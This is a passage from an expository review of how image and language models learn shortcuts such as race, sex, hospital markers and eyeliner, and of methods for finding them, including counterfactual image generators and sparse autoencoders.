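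Cropping lowered the race AUC only on CheXpert, the external dataset. The researchers conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. The race layer was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so its lower score on CheXpert may mean that the cues it learned transferred badly, not that the network encoded less about race. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035.

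### Thirteen detectors

In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) used 13 detectors to search the activations of several image models for race, sex and age, and counted how many detectors flagged each attribute. Six or seven flagged race on CheXpert, and five did on MIMIC-CXR.

These counts overstate the evidence. Three of the 13 detectors always raised an alarm, even on artificial data with no shortcut. Without them, three or four of ten detectors flagged race on CheXpert and two of ten on MIMIC-CXR. A fourth detector, which looks at frequencies, also raised a false alarm every time on artificial data with 512 numbers per image, and at least one of the image models produces 768. In every model, the same detectors flagged both race and age, which suggests that the yes-or-no counts leave out a good deal of information.

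The linear probes among the detectors found sex easily but missed race. Cajas and colleagues infer that the models encode race in a weaker, more scattered or nonlinear form, and warn that an auditor who relied on probes could wrongly clear a model. The warning is sensible, but other researchers detected race with a single added layer, which is much like a linear probe. The difference may be due to the detection threshold or to the samples, which had 2,000 films or fewer. Cajas and colleagues also merged all non-White patients in MIMIC-CXR into one group. They state that finding race in the activations does not show that a model relies on it.

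### Changing race in the image

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, tested use directly. They trained a generative model to produce versions of the same chest X-ray as if the patient were Asian, Black or White, and checked whether a diagnostic model's answer changed. A model passes if

E[ŷ | do(A = a), Z = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), Z = z]

Here ŷ is the diagnosis, A is the patient's race, Z is everything else in the image, and "do" means the experimenter sets the value. The two sides are the average diagnoses for the same film with race set to two different values.

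To make the versions, the generative model compresses a film into a short code. A second network adjusts the code until it contains as little information about race as possible, and the generative model then rebuilds the film once for each race. A paired t-test checks whether the diagnoses differ by more than chance would explain. The conversion seems to work fairly well. A classifier that separated real films of White and Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 reached only 0.56 when converted films replaced one of the groups.

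Ma and colleagues ran the test on 100 diagnostic models for each of the two public collections. They estimated how often each model's expected diagnosis was unaffected by race, and counted a model as strongly biased if this happened less than 80% of the time. The test flagged about 96% of the strongly biased models and 15% of the others. Some of the 15% may be correct detections, since a model above the 80% threshold can still depend somewhat on race. For pleural effusion, every model was below the threshold in both collections, which is consistent with the difference that Glocker and colleagues could not remove.

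The estimate of bias depends on the same generative model as the test, so their agreement is less conclusive than it looks. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answer, the test flagged 96% of the biased models but also 22% of the nearly unbiased ones. The test can also give wrong results if the code still contains racial information, or if the generator adds something that a diagnostic model misclassifies as disease. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend that radiologists inspect the generated X-rays.

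The test covers only self-reported race, and it needs films with race labels to train the generator. The generator changes whatever distinguishes the racial groups in those films, which could include contrast, patient position and anatomy at once, so an auditor cannot tell from a positive result which of these changed the diagnosis.

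## Sex predicted from the retina and the search for its signal

Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, although eye doctors knew of no sign of sex in such photographs. Researchers have since proposed several possible signs and measured some of them in new images. The measured signs are real but weak and explain only a small part of the networks' success.

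The result comes from Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, which appeared in a journal in 2018. They trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a British research study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. These are the results on new UK Biobank patients:

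| Trait | Network | Without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age (average error, years) | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error, mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Body-mass index (average error) | 3.29 | 3.62 |

For the last three traits, the comparison is with guessing the average for everyone.

The AUC for sex was also 0.97 on new EyePACS patients. A network that only recognized the source of a photograph would have scored 0.5 in each test, because each test used a single source. But both sources had supplied training images, so the network was not tested at a new hospital. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

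Later networks also predicted sex, though less accurately. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one by Korot and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on images from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs from a mixed population of clinic patients.

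Poplin and colleagues used attention maps, a kind of heat map, to find where in the image the information was. Three eye doctors looked at 100 maps for each trait without knowing which trait a map belonged to. For sex, they agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps do not show whether a man's optic disc is larger, paler or sharper than a woman's. The maps also came from smaller networks trained only for this purpose, so they may not show what the more accurate networks relied on.

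A high AUC is compatible with two explanations. Men's and women's retinas may differ in a way that nobody had noticed, which would be a discovery, or the photographs may differ for some reason peculiar to the data, such as which men and women were photographed.

### Changing one attribute at a time

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to find out what such a network responds to without listing concepts first. The method generates counterfactual images, which are versions of an image with one attribute changed and the rest kept as similar as possible. It tries to change attributes separately, whereas the generator that Ma and colleagues used for race changed everything that distinguished the groups at once.

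The researchers first train an ordinary classifier, for example to predict sex. Then they train an image generator called StylEx on the same photographs. An encoder E compresses a photograph X into a code, and a generator G rebuilds the photograph from the code and the classifier's output. Training minimizes

L = L_adv + 0.1 × L_rec + 0.1 × L_cls

L_adv is low when another network cannot tell the rebuilt images from real ones, and L_rec is low when the rebuilt image resembles the original. L_cls compares the classifier's probabilities for the two images:

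L_cls = KL( C(X), C(G(E(X))) )

Here C is the classifier, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the classifier gives the original a 0.90 probability of being male and the copy 0.89, the penalty is about 0.0005. If it gives the copy only 0.60, the penalty is 0.23. Without this term, the generator could produce a convincing copy that lacked the faint cue the classifier relies on.

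StylEx builds each image from 5,952 adjustable numbers, or coordinates. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, half from each class, and reran the classifier. For each class, they recorded the share of images whose prediction changed by more than 0.15.

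The researchers kept a coordinate if it changed the prediction for more than roughly 10% of eyes in both classes or 20% in one. A coordinate that changed the prediction for 130 of 500 male eyes (26%) and 40 of 500 female eyes (8%) would meet this threshold because of the male eyes. Raising and lowering the coordinate also had to push the prediction in opposite directions. The researchers adjusted the 10% threshold by hand for each classifier so that about ten coordinates remained.

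Finally, they showed the altered images as short animations to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and machine-learning engineers. The clinicians described what changed, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier.

### Eyeliner, dark X-rays and collarbones

Lang and colleagues applied the method to eight tasks on three kinds of image. These are some of the attributes they found:

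| Task | AUC | What raised the prediction | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, from the outer eye | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin, from the outer eye | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| | | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounder |
| High long-term blood sugar, from the outer eye | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign |
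| Smoking, from the retina | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known sign |
| High blood pressure, from the retina | 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known sign |
| Male sex, from the retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina | Possible new sign, or an effect of the dataset |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| | | Darker image | Probable confounder |
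| Black race, from chest X-rays | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Unresolved |
| | | Smaller upper lungs, lower collarbones | Probable confounders |

The known signs are a useful check because nobody had given the program a list of them. But Lang and colleagues had meant to use only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, and the classifiers for smoking and blood sugar were well below that.

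Eyeliner is the best example of an unlisted shortcut here, since hardly anyone listing concepts for anaemia would include it. To look for confounders, the researchers had also trained the same classifier to predict sex and age. Adding eyeliner raised its predictions of both female sex and low haemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that makeup was probably an indicator of sex and not of anything in the blood.

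The dark chest X-rays probably reflect how staff took them. Portable machines, which staff use for sicker patients, produce films of more variable exposure. (The paper's summary calls these films underexposed, but its results describe darker, overexposed ones.)

The collarbone attribute may also reflect how staff take the film. Collarbones usually appear higher on portable films, and the panel had expected Black patients to have more portable films because they are hospitalized more often. In this dataset, however, staff took 69% of Black patients' films from the front, the usual portable view, compared with 76% of White patients' films. The direction of the attribute therefore fits the data, but the view alone would give an AUC of only about 0.53.

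The vessels behind the retina were more visible in images that the classifier labelled male, the reverse of what earlier research suggested. The panel suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in UK Biobank. More visible vessels could therefore indicate sex in this collection but not in another.

Another attribute from the blood-sugar task was a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts reasoned that the ring would go with worse blood sugar, because diabetes control tends to worsen over time. When it turned out to go with better blood sugar, they suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were healthier. Plots of the data supported part of this account, but the experts had found a plausible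 explanation for each direction, so a plausible interpretation is only a hypothesis.

### What a generator can miss or invent

StylEx can miss a shortcut at several steps. A change in the colour or shading of the whole image could depend on the coordinates that Lang and colleagues discarded. A tag that appears on 2% of films might affect too few images to pass the 10% threshold, unless the generator could add it to films that lacked it. The panel didn't have time to discuss every attribute, so one expert in each field chose which to cover, partly by whether the change was clear and physiologically plausible. This makes sense in a search for new biology, but an auditor looking for shortcuts should probably start with the implausible attributes.

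Lang and colleagues report that the experts could see some attributes change in the animation but could not describe or explain the change. An auditor could still save such an unnamed attribute and measure how strongly it shifts the prediction in the next version of the model.

The generator can also make an attribute look more important than it is. About 95% of the values in a bell curve lie within two standard deviations of the average, so shifting an average image by four takes it far outside the normal range. A classifier may then react strongly to eyeliner thicker than any real patient wears. Lang and colleagues warn that large changes can produce unrealistic images, and that the method works best on standardized pictures such as X-rays.

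Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, describe similar problems with earlier generators of retinal images. One method turned diseased retinas into "healthy" ones by covering the damage with unnatural blood vessels. Others failed to separate patient traits from camera type, image quality or lighting. An auditor who saw a vessel change in such an image could mistake an artifact of the generator for a feature the classifier uses.

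Their own method uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images in many small steps. It adds noise to a real photograph up to the halfway point, then removes it while a classifier steers each step toward "diseased" or "healthy" and a penalty keeps the result close to the original. Experts could not tell the resulting retinal photographs from real ones. The method has two drawbacks for auditing. Part of the steering comes from a second classifier trained to resist tiny manipulations, so the changes may not match what the original classifier uses. The method also changes everything relevant at once, so an obvious lesion could distract from a subtle shortcut.

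*RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds one disease to a chest X-ray without findings. When the researchers tested existing models on the edited X-rays, the models also raised their predictions for other diseases. This could mean that the models treat one disease as a cue for another because the two often occur together, or that the program also adds traces of the other. Someone must choose which disease to add, so this is closer to a concept test than to StylEx.

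### Fourteen hypotheses about the retina

An attribute is stronger evidence if someone can measure it in real images without the generator or the classifier. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues took such measurements for sex prediction from the retina, which they studied with their own network instead of StylEx.

The researchers trained the network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, far fewer than the 1.8 million Poplin and colleagues used. Its AUC was 0.73 on new images from a hospital in Vancouver and 0.66 on images from a public collection. They then studied heat maps and images that a program had altered so that the network would rate them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc. From these impressions, the researchers wrote 14 specific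 hypotheses, such as "the optic disc is larger in men" and "the vessels have more branches in men".

They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine held up. They retested those nine on another 400, correcting for the number of tests, and five held up again. The table gives the difference between men and women in standard deviations. The last column gives the AUC calculated from the difference in the 400 photographs, using AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference and Φ is the bell-curve function used in the calculation for race.

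| Sign in male eyes | Difference, 100 images | Difference, 400 images | AUC from this sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| More vessels in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

All five differences shrank, and the four vessel differences fell by about two thirds or more. This usually happens when researchers pick the most striking results from a small sample, because chance helped make them striking. The larger optic disc dropped out altogether, falling from 0.71 to 0.12. Without the second test, the researchers would have reported nine signs, most of them greatly exaggerated.

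The published p-values match one-sided tests, which is reasonable because the researchers had predicted the direction of each difference. With two-sided tests and equal numbers of men and women, the differences in vessel length and in the upper outer quarter would not be significant after the correction.

The five signs also overlap, because a retina with more branches has more branching points and usually a greater vessel length. If the number of branching points and the darkness of the ring were unrelated, a program that combined them would reach an AUC of about 0.61. Poplin and colleagues' networks reached 0.97, so they must have relied mostly on something else or on many more signs like these.

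Delavari and colleagues next tried to teach the signs to people. In each trial, a participant saw one male and one female retina and tried to pick the male one. The share of correct choices in such a test is equivalent to an AUC, so it can be compared with the networks' figures. Before training, 26 eye doctors were right 51.6% of the time and 31 people without experience were right 52.0% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, both groups reached 66%.

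The doctors' years of experience gave them no advantage, which suggests that the hard part was finding the signs rather than learning to see them. But the training included 50 practice pairs with the correct answers, and no group practised without first hearing about the signs, so some of the improvement may come from cues the participants noticed themselves.

The study shows that the signs exist in these photographs, but it does not show that the network uses them. That would require testing the network on images with the branches or the ring altered. The 500 test photographs came from the same Vancouver hospital that supplied a third of the images used to develop the network, so the five signs still need to be tested on photographs from another hospital.

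### Later evidence on the retina

The group's next study ruled out some confounders but did not provide that test. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) used 2,967 photographs from EyePACS patients with diabetic eye disease. The men and women were closely matched for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar. Two networks still predicted sex, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75, so the prediction does not require large differences in those variables.

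In healthy eyes, the heat maps had highlighted similar areas for both sexes, but in diabetic eyes they highlighted the macula (the centre of the retina) for women and the optic disc and outer vessels for men. The researchers hypothesise that the disease may affect men and women differently. They did not remeasure the five signs.

Researchers have also found a sex difference without using a network. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) reports that women have a thinner macula than men, even after adjustment for the length of the eye. Optical coherence tomography scans measure thickness, which ordinary photographs do not. Munk and colleagues' networks had an AUC of 0.90 with full scans and 0.80 with photographs, which would make sense if thickness carries some of the signal. Still, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes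 mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

### Knee X-rays and refried beans

A network can also make an unexpected prediction that almost certainly has nothing to do with biology. Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, showed this in 2024 with over 25,000 knee X-rays from a national arthritis study. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they trained networks to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. The networks did better than chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) reports that the network predicting who avoided refried beans had moderate accuracy and spurious heat maps.

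According to Dartmouth Health's summary, Hill and colleagues think the networks predicted bean consumption from differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, not from the knees themselves. As with pneumonia, recognizing the site helps whenever the trait is more common at one site than at another. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks used others, and the corrections helped only a little. A network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

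The networks alone provide the same kind of evidence for beans as for sex. In both cases, a network predicts a trait that no expert can see in the image, and someone can produce a heat map for the prediction. Most people reject the result about beans because it is absurd, but that is a poor reason to reject a new finding, since many eye doctors in 2016 might have thought it absurd to predict sex from a photograph of the retina.

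### Telling a new sign from a shortcut

It would be easier to tell a new biological sign from an accident of the data if people could measure the sign without the network, if the result were replicated at other sites, and if a mechanism connected the trait to the image. The beans result has none of this support. The retinal vessel signs have weak evidence of the first kind and still need replication and a mechanism.

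A feature can be measurable and replicate across clinics and still be a shortcut. Anyone can measure the thickness of eyeliner, for example, and it would probably predict low haemoglobin at any clinic where women wear more of it than men. Only the mechanism identifies it as a shortcut, because eyeliner is related to the patient's sex and not to her blood. An auditor can check this by looking only at women of similar age. If eyeliner no longer predicts haemoglobin among them, it was only an indicator of sex and age. A paler eye surface should still predict it, because anaemia causes the paleness.

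The retinal signs of sex could simply reflect size. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) examines whether a sex index computed from retinal photographs is related to body height or eye length. If the vessel signs followed from eye length, they would be real anatomy, but they would lead a network to misclassify tall women and short men.

A well-established sign of sex can be a shortcut for a different task. A network that predicts sex can legitimately use a darker ring around the optic disc. If a network that grades diabetic eye disease used the same ring because the men in its training data happened to have more severe disease, it would overestimate the disease in healthy men.

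## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders and then naming them

The researchers who looked for signs of sex in the retina could propose only signs they had noticed. In unsupervised concept discovery, a program extracts recurring patterns from a model without a list of what to look for. A person or another model then names each pattern.

ACE, the program that found the basketball jerseys, was an early version of this approach. For each class, Ghorbani and colleagues cut each of 50 images into 15, then 50, then 80 segments, which gave 7,250 pieces ranging from textures to whole objects. The program then grouped the pieces and discarded any that fitted no group, such as a patch of grass from the only police-van photograph with grass in it. This step could also throw out a watermark that appears in only a few images. When the researchers removed the five most important remaining groups from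 the images, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Newer methods look for patterns in a model's activations. Single neurons are poor units for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Peng and colleagues explain that this design assumes a collection of texts or images may contain many concepts, but a single sentence or image contains very few.

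An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature values z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned tables of weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, much like a concept activation vector for which nobody had to collect examples. Training minimizes

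L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstructed activations. The second penalizes the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly, either as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the two-feature version and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the one-feature version, so training pushes the SAE towards the single feature. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature values.

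The loss doesn't use labels or a list of concepts, so the features come without names. A person can name a feature by looking at the inputs on which its value is highest. Since a dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually use a language model to name them. They show it some texts on which the feature is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the first group has in common. To score the name, a language model marks which other texts contain the named concept, and the researchers check how well the marks agree with the feature's values. For images, a vision-language model can write the description, or a program can pick the closest phrase from a list.

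### Professors and nurses

A dictionary covers what a model encodes, most of which is irrelevant to any given decision. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore ranked features by their effect on a classifier's output and had a person judge only the top-ranked ones.

They used short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and accuracy on similar biographies could not show whether a classifier relied on gender or profession. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

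To measure a feature's effect, they compared the classifier's error with and without it:

effect = m(x with the feature set to 0) − m(x)

Here m is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right answer. If switching off a feature lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the effect is about 0.41. A separate run for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients.

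This left 67 features. For each one, they read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly, looked at which words it made more or less likely, and decided whether it was related to profession. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant and set those to zero, including features that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be 50% if gender doesn't affect the answer.

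| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 judged features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

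After the researchers switched off the judged features and retrained the classifier, it did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although they never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor to repair it. This is an advantage over testing at a new hospital, because an auditor with data like those behind the COVID-19 classifiers might have no balanced X-rays to test on but could still read a list of features. The choice of features also mattered, since switching off the same number of random features in a later version of the experiment left the accuracy at 61.8%.

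Still, the researchers had arranged the confounding themselves, so the people judging the features knew that gender was the shortcut. Marks and colleagues say the method works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance", and its steps don't require that knowledge. But a judge who didn't know the shortcut might not have picked out the same 55 features. The experiments with dog-breed classifiers showed how much it helps to know what might be wrong.

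The shortcut was also an easy one. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post about Marks and colleagues' procedure, SHIFT, reports that switching off only the 10 features closest to the input, which respond to particular words, gives an accuracy of 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies gives 93.7% without an SAE. The post concludes that the test is too simple, not that the method is bad, and that seems right. However, someone has to realize that gender is the problem before she can delete the gendered words, and the feature list could have helped her notice it.

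An auditor also has to choose how to rank the features. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off SAE features in a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, to reduce stereotypes. Ranking features by their effect on the output worked for stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, but ranking them by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut can't tell in advance which ranking will place its features near the top, so she should probably read the top features in both.

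She must also allow for what the dictionary leaves out. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the rebuilt activations missed 1 to 15% of the variation in the originals. The researchers ranked this remainder alongside the features, so they could see when it affected the output, but it has no single direction to name.

### Using a list to find what is not on it

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated the naming of concepts in image models. They applied their program, SemanticLens, to ordinary neurons, but it can also process SAE features.

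For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, about 30 of them, and crops each to the part that matters. A second model, trained on images and captions like CLIP, converts every crop into a list of numbers, and the program averages these lists. Because the second model also converts phrases into numbers of the same kind, the program can measure how similar a neuron is to any phrase. The score for a list of phrases is

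a = max over phrases [ s(phrase, neuron) − s(empty phrase, neuron) ]

where s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.21 to "curved horns", 0.24 to "palm tree" and 0.25 to an empty phrase. Both differences are negative, so the neuron gets no label, and SemanticLens flags it as unexpected.

With SemanticLens, the auditor lists valid concepts and known shortcuts, then looks by hand at the important neurons that match neither list. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the researchers inspected the unexpected neurons for the class "ox" and found some that respond to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. Each unmatched neuron comes with its own images, which a person can examine. ICON, the method that divides up a layer's variation, reports what is left over only as a percentage.

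Dreyer and colleagues then tested how much the classifier relied on such cues by generating pictures without an ox. Testing each cue alone made the problem look negligible. With only an Indian person, only a palm tree or only a cart, the "ox" output stayed well below its level for real oxen, and it separated these pictures from those of real oxen with an AUC above 0.98. When all three cues appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

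They also audited 26 other classes and found neurons for spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". The experiment with oxen makes this less worrying, because it shows that a relevant neuron may have little effect by itself.

### Known and unknown concepts

According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after they did badly in large evaluations. One evaluation used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In another, four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than an SAE at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting also worked better than an SAE for making a model write about a chosen topic.

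Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern concepts the researcher already had in mind. An SAE has no advantage there, because its reconstructed activations cannot contain more information than the original ones. They think SAEs are useful for finding concepts the researcher has not thought of.

In their main example, the researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model name those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. The same approach showed that people choosing between chatbot answers often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability. A model trained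 on those choices could learn both preferences, and few people would have listed the second as a suspected shortcut.

Peng and colleagues add that mistakes matter less in this kind of work because, once a feature has a name, a researcher can label the data for that concept and test it directly, without the SAE. If the feature was unreliable or the name was wrong, the prediction fails. This addresses the worry about false leads well, but no later test can reveal a shortcut that never became a feature.

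Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a rough measure of how many concepts a dictionary misses. They trained SAEs on an image model without labels and checked whether the features matched the object classes in ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. They counted a class as found if some feature detected it with an average precision of at least 0.3, an undemanding threshold.

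| Method | Share of classes found | Purity of the top examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| Principal components | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Standard SAE | 26.4% | 0.748 |

The SAE did much better than the older methods but still missed almost three quarters of the classes. A variant that trains dictionaries of several sizes together raised the share of classes found to 40.5%. Clustering found the fewest classes but had the highest purity, which is the share of a feature's 16 strongest examples that show the right object. Purity is therefore a poor measure of how complete a dictionary is.

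Beattie and colleagues also ranked features by how well they separated pairs of butterfly subspecies that look almost alike. Their score, twice the distance between the AUC and 0.5, consistently ranked known distinguishing marks highly. They say that they rediscovered known traits and that finding unknown ones is future work. An auditor could similarly rank features by how well they separate a model's positive predictions from its negative ones.

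### Different dictionaries from the same data

Two SAEs trained on the same activations routinely find different features, even when only their random starting values differ. This makes it hard to say which features belong to the model. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond SAEs* that the features might be artifacts of training. A feature's top examples alone cannot rule this out, because a network places similar inputs close together, so even a random direction will usually have top examples that resemble one another.

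Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features either. Choi and colleagues made artificial activations from 12,288 known features and trained a TopK SAE on them. The SAE accounted for 40% of the variation, but the average similarity between its directions and the true ones was only 0.18, and its feature values had a correlation of 0.02 with the true values. With 3,072 features, the same design recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98. Nobody knows which case a real model resembles.

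The researchers blame part of the problem on the encoder, which has to calculate all the feature values in one step. Their October 2026 method, ConSDL, instead searches for each input's best values in many small steps before updating the dictionary. It also corrects the values for the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and discourages features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction. ConSDL recovered the known features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

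On four real models, where the true features are unknown, they compared dictionaries from different random starts. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.84, 17.6% above the average for six existing designs, and feature values agreed 35.9% better. The gains over the best existing design were smaller, at 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for values. For the image model CLIP, about 9,000 of the 12,288 features recurred across runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard SAE.

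These are small models, and ConSDL takes more computation. Two dictionaries could also agree and both be wrong, although in the artificial data agreement between runs correlated closely with recovery of the true features. For an auditor, instability is mainly a reason to distrust a result that shows no shortcuts, because if each run finds features that the other lacks, neither dictionary is complete. A feature that appears in only one run may still be a genuine shortcut, and she can test it by switching it off and seeing whether the output changes.

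Features also change with the size of the dictionary. A broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrow ones in a larger one. It may also stop responding to cases that narrower features cover, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with "a" might stop responding to words beginning with "as". Either change could hide a shortcut. If "hospital tag" split into 20 features for 20 kinds of tag, each might have too small an effect to reach the top of the ranking. If the general feature remained but missed some tags, switching it off would remove only part of the shortcut.

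Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply that SAEs find more consistent directions when compared across a wide range of sizes. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large models that turn text into numbers. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Such a match is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

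Broad features that had split also tended to return in the largest dictionaries. The feature for "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered, but it did not get worse when the smaller SAEs could use more features at once. Splitting may therefore result largely from forcing the SAE to use too few features at once.

Their explanation is that larger dictionaries recover more and more of the model's true features, starting with the most common. If the model's activations really are sums of such features, they prove that a dictionary of size m recovers a feature when

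p ≥ C × T(m)

Here p is the share of inputs that contain the feature, T(m) is the sum of these shares for features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. If C were 5 and T(m) were 0.01, the guarantee would cover features present in at least 5% of inputs. In simulations, sparse autoencoders recover many more features than the guarantee requires, but the order in which features appear is a problem for auditors, because a tag on a few films would be among the last.

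The proof also requires that features sometimes occur separately. If every film from one hospital had both a tag and a dark border, no dictionary trained on those films could separate the two. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem because their SAEs came from a general language model rather than from the biographies, in which every nurse was a woman. An auditor of a medical model may have only the confounded films to train on.

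### Patterns without a good name

An auditor can find patterns without a list of concepts, but still needs a vocabulary to name them. In SemanticLens, the vocabulary is the user's list of phrases. A neuron that matches none of them gets no label, so the auditor at least knows to look at it. A language model asked what some examples have in common will nearly always give an answer, which may be wrong or too broad.

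A feature's name can hide that the feature mixes several meanings. In the work on dictionary sizes, one feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate features in the dictionary of 131,072. A naming model might reasonably call the mixed feature "transform". If a classifier relied on only one of the meanings, an auditor reading that name could not tell which.

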